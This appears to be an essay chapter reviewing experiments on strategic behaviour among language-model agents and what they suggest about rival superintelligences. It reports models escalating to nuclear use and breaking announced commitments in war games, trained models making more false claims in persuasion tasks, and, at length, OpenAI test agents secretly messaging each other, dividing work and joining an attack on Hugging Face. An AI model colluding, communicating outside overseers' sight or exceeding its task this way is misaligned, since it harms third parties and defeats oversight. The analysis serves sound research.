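The prisoner's dilemma changes when the players expect to meet again, because each can punish the other for defecting. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) used the repeated game to test models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic against ten simple strategies from earlier research. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got nothing. Each model received the payoffs, the history of the match and the probability that the match would end after any given round, along with instructions to maximise its total score.

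Suppose the match ends after each round with probability p, and the opponent cooperates until the other player defects, then defects for the rest of the match. On average, a player that always cooperates gets 3/p points and one that always defects gets 5 + (1 − p)/p. Always cooperating therefore scores higher when p is below one half.

Six of the seven tournaments began with two copies of each of twelve players, and every copy played every other. After each of five phases, strategies with high scores gained copies and those with low scores lost them. The table gives the results for the newer Google and OpenAI models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini:

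| Chance that the match ends after each round | Gemini's rate of cooperation | GPT's rate of cooperation | Gemini copies at the end | GPT copies at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% | 2 | 3 |
| 25% | 77% | 87% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 2% | 96% | 16 | 0 |

When matches were likely to end right away, Gemini almost stopped cooperating, while GPT-4o mini cooperated more than ever and had died out by the third phase. The only survivor besides Gemini was a strategy that defects first and then copies its opponent's last move. That strategy defects nearly all the time against Gemini, so the two survivors each get 1 point a round when they could have had 3 by cooperating.

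This tournament supports the view that competition selects for ruthless agents. It also suggests how rapid change could make matters worse. If an agent's partner may be powerless by next month, the agent can't count on it to reward cooperation or punish defection, much as if the match were about to end.

The same Gemini model was far less ruthless when the game was likely to last longer. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran a final tournament at p = 10 per cent, with four copies each of Gemini, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, one hand-written strategy and a player that moved at random. All three language models cooperated in more than 92 per cent of their moves. Gemini finished with six copies, Claude with five and GPT with three, while the random player died out. This modestly supports the view that capable agents can reach a settlement with one another, although these agents did so through reciprocity,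 without a treaty or a merger.

At p = 25 per cent, the numbers of the twelve players didn't change at all, but this apparent stability may be partly due to rounding. A strategy with two copies usually had to score about 12 per cent above average to gain a copy, or 13 per cent below average to lose one. In a large population, though, a steady 10 per cent advantage would double a strategy's numbers in about four phases. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once, so nobody knows how often the same players would win.

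### Conflict in simulated nuclear crises

Newer models behaved much more aggressively in a harsher setting. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play two-player games as the leaders of nuclear-armed states. On each turn, both leaders made an announcement and chose an action without seeing the other's choice, and the action didn't have to match the announcement. The possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

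At least one side used nuclear weapons on the battlefield in 95 per cent of the games. The models could choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender, but none ever did, even when losing. When one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other became less aggressive only 25 per cent of the time.

Claude's announcements were less reliable when more was at stake. It did what it had announced in 84 per cent of its low-level actions, but in the middle range, where the conflict was becoming nuclear, it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. Rival superintelligences might likewise break an important promise after keeping many minor ones.

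These results seem to count against both a balance of power and a settlement, though the game's design made some of them likely. Threats rarely worked, nobody conceded anything, and every game had a winner. But a state won by eliminating the other or by being ahead at the end, so the game resembled a competition for rank and left little room for a bargain. The leaders also had no way to make a binding agreement.

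The instructions probably affected the models' behavior too. They described one leader as tolerant of risk, and some told the players that the opportunity might not come again. In every game about a rising and a declining power, Payne found models arguing that they should act before it was too late. Fearon's theory of preventive war would predict this, but the models may only have been repeating their instructions.

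GPT-5.2 seemed to behave very differently when games had deadlines. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one, often by escalating suddenly near the end. If its six wins had fallen at random among the twelve games, the chance of all six being in games with deadlines would have been about 3 per cent. However, the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

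Some of the differences came from the models rather than the scenario. In one crisis over an alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack, and their game ended after 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same crisis for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, although one side slowly lost territory throughout. Theories that predict war or peace from the number and strength of the powers therefore leave out something important, at least for these models. The character that developers give an agent may matter just as much.

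Two copies of Claude playing each other, however, used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and finished the game by the seventh. They had the same weights (the numbers set in training) but played opposing leaders, which fits the earlier point that copies with different goals can still fight.

The simulation also included accidents, in which a model's action was occasionally replaced with a more aggressive one and only that model knew the change was not deliberate. About 86 per cent of the games had at least one accident. Accidents twice turned a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out nuclear war, while Gemini chose all-out war once. A balance of power among superintelligences would have to survive mistakes of this kind, which would be harder if each side had only seconds to judge whether the other had acted deliberately.

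### Competition for customers and votes

Competition between companies may harm people outside it, even when the companies don't want to destroy one another. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that people would prefer. Each model wrote two versions of a text, and another AI model, playing 20 different readers, chose between them. Training then made the model more likely to write texts like the more popular version.

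In the training method shown below, the models also learned to predict the readers' comments. In each setting, El and Zou tested them on 1,024 new products, candidates or news stories. A separate AI model checked the sales pitches for misrepresentation and the other texts for disinformation.

| Setting and model | Share of comparisons won against the untrained model | Texts with false claims before training | Texts with false claims after training |
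|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. They were less closely linked to success than the paper's title suggests. After training, Qwen's sales pitches contained more false claims but won hardly any more often, while Llama's social media posts contained fewer and won more often. The main comparison is with untrained models, so it can't fully separate the effect of competition from the effect of more training on the models' own writing.

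Human readers, like the simulated ones, tended to prefer the trained model's writing. When El and Zou showed people pairs of Llama's product descriptions, the readers chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent.

This experiment gives some support to the argument that selection can favour bad behaviour without any agent wanting power. Training kept whatever readers liked, and readers couldn't always tell what was true. But the experiment doesn't show that the models would try to expand or take anyone's resources. A further test could give readers the facts and let them reject false claims. If training then favoured honesty, the result would support the reply that how bad selection's effects are depends on who does the selecting.

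The harm here does not fit neatly into any of the three kinds of failure, because people want sellers to compete and the harm falls on customers. Hammond and colleagues treat selection pressure as a separate risk factor that can contribute to all three.

### Unwanted cooperation among OpenAI's agents

Real agents cooperated on a much larger scale in July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them for a security test, intending each to work alone on its own task. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

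This is closest to collusion, although the agents weren't really rivals, since one agent's success didn't reduce another's chance of passing. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, so they had a common interest in finding another way to get a passing score, and an agent usually lost nothing by sharing a discovery.

The agents soon divided the work. One acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others passed parts of their assignments on. Of 30 agents that METR chose at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to this coordinator. The coordinator had taken over the notes of an earlier agent that had the same task but less computing budget left. The agents also traded a little. For example, one offered to help keep another's work running if the other would do the same for it.

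Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group. Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left, and sometimes pressed them hard to volunteer. But the agents also considered their own interests. One called off an experiment it had prepared after estimating that the experiment had perhaps a 20 per cent chance of ruining the agent's task and less than a 5 per cent chance of being useful.

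When the attack began, 533 OpenAI agents had been on the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90 per cent of them joined in. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but METR found that they wanted to help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their peers. Only a small minority of the agents launched ever used the board, so the 90 per cent figure doesn't describe OpenAI's agents in general.

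Most of the participants were also very similar. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the main model was unreleased and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. Agents often understood very cryptic messages immediately. METR suggests this may have been because the sender and the reader were the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

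That is a serious problem for plans like Brin's, in which AIs keep one another in check, because agents that so readily understand and help one another would do this poorly. The incident is weaker evidence that rival superintelligences would reach a settlement, because the agents didn't have to divide territory or give up weapons, and none of them could gain much by betraying the others.

### Miscoordination within the group

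Even agents working towards the same goal got in one another's way. They developed rules for shared work that let an agent veto a step or ask the others to wait. In one case, a file disappeared and the agent responsible for it didn't answer. Another agent waited, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The responsible agent later returned and thanked it. In another case, an agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead.

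Agents also overwrote one another's work. One accidentally impersonated another and set off an action nobody wanted. Some then began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could check who sent them. By 13 July, at least 19 agents had published keys and the group had exchanged 429 signed messages, though at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

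Present agents had therefore built, without being told to, a small part of what a treaty among superintelligences would need. A signature proves who made a promise but doesn't show whether they will keep it. The agents' mistakes cast some doubt on the assumption that a million copies with one goal would act as a single power. Superintelligences would presumably coordinate better, but they might also attempt much more complicated plans.

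The details are less certain than the exact numbers make them look. METR had so much material that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and a small part of the activity was missing from the records. The main findings are unlikely to be wrong about whether the agents cooperated, because they rest on many messages and about 1,300 transcripts.

### What may carry over to superintelligences

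The agents in these studies had almost nothing of their own to lose. When a simulated war ended, the model playing the defeated leader didn't lose any computers or have its goals changed. An agent with lasting resources might be more cautious about nuclear war, but it might also be less willing to sacrifice itself for others. OpenAI's agents had their own tasks to protect, but many were near the end of their runs, so they lost little by making a sacrifice.

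People gave most of the models their aims. Payne's crisis game can show how a model pursues victory when playing a national leader, but not whether it would want to lead a nation. Some models worried that rivals everywhere would see them as weak if they backed down, but this concern for reputation within the role isn't evidence that they valued rank for its own sake.

The Hugging Face incident is more informative about what agents do without instructions, because OpenAI hadn't asked them to work together. Even so, they may have learned to do so in training. Greenblatt notes that OpenAI said agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. If sharing information raised some agents' scores, training could have made later agents more likely to share it. The same process could produce superintelligences that cooperate or ones that conspire against people, depending on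 which behavior succeeded.

Imitation is another possible explanation. Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about Cold War strategy, and Gemini's output described its unpredictability as useful, much as President Nixon hoped to frighten his enemies by seeming mad. The scenario had also described one of the leaders as unpredictable. This explanation isn't reassuring about present systems, because an agent that imitates a reckless leader can do as much harm as one that has its own reasons for acting recklessly. But it would make the experiments a weaker guide to superintelligences, which might work out strategies found in no human story.

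The studies also used models of very different ages, and behaviour can change a lot from one version to the next. In the repeated games at p = 25 per cent, the older Gemini model cooperated in 47 per cent of its moves and the newer one in 77 per cent. The models in those games date from 2025 or earlier, and developers had released much stronger models than GPT-5.2 by late 2026.

### An experiment to separate the four views

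A better test would give several agents resources that carry over from one round to the next. Each agent could spend them on growth, attack, defence, or support for a weaker party that stood for people. Researchers could then vary the size of the leader's head start, the speed of growth, and whether the agents could make binding agreements. The four views predict different results:

| View | Expected result |
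|---|---|
| One agent prevails | A small head start usually leaves one survivor, especially when growth is fast |
| Competition continues | Several survive, but those that spend the least on anything except growth end up with most of the resources |
| A balance of power holds | Several survive, spend heavily on defence and unite against whichever becomes strongest |
| The agents settle | Attacks and military spending fall sharply once binding agreements are possible |

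The share that the weaker party keeps should be a separate result, since people could do badly under any of the four.

The experiment should also compare copies of one model with models from different developers. It should compare agents that try to get as much as possible with agents that try to get more than their rivals. The choices should be described as a war in some games and as an abstract problem with the same payoffs in others. If the agents fought only when the game was called a war, imitation would be the likely explanation.

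Researchers would still have to choose how easy attack is compared with defence in the experiment. It could show how agents respond to a given balance between the two, but not what that balance would be among superintelligences.

It would also need many more games than the present studies have; Payne's tournament had 21. Suppose one agent prevails in half the games when growth is slow and in 70 per cent when it is fast. Researchers would need about 90 games at each speed to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard.
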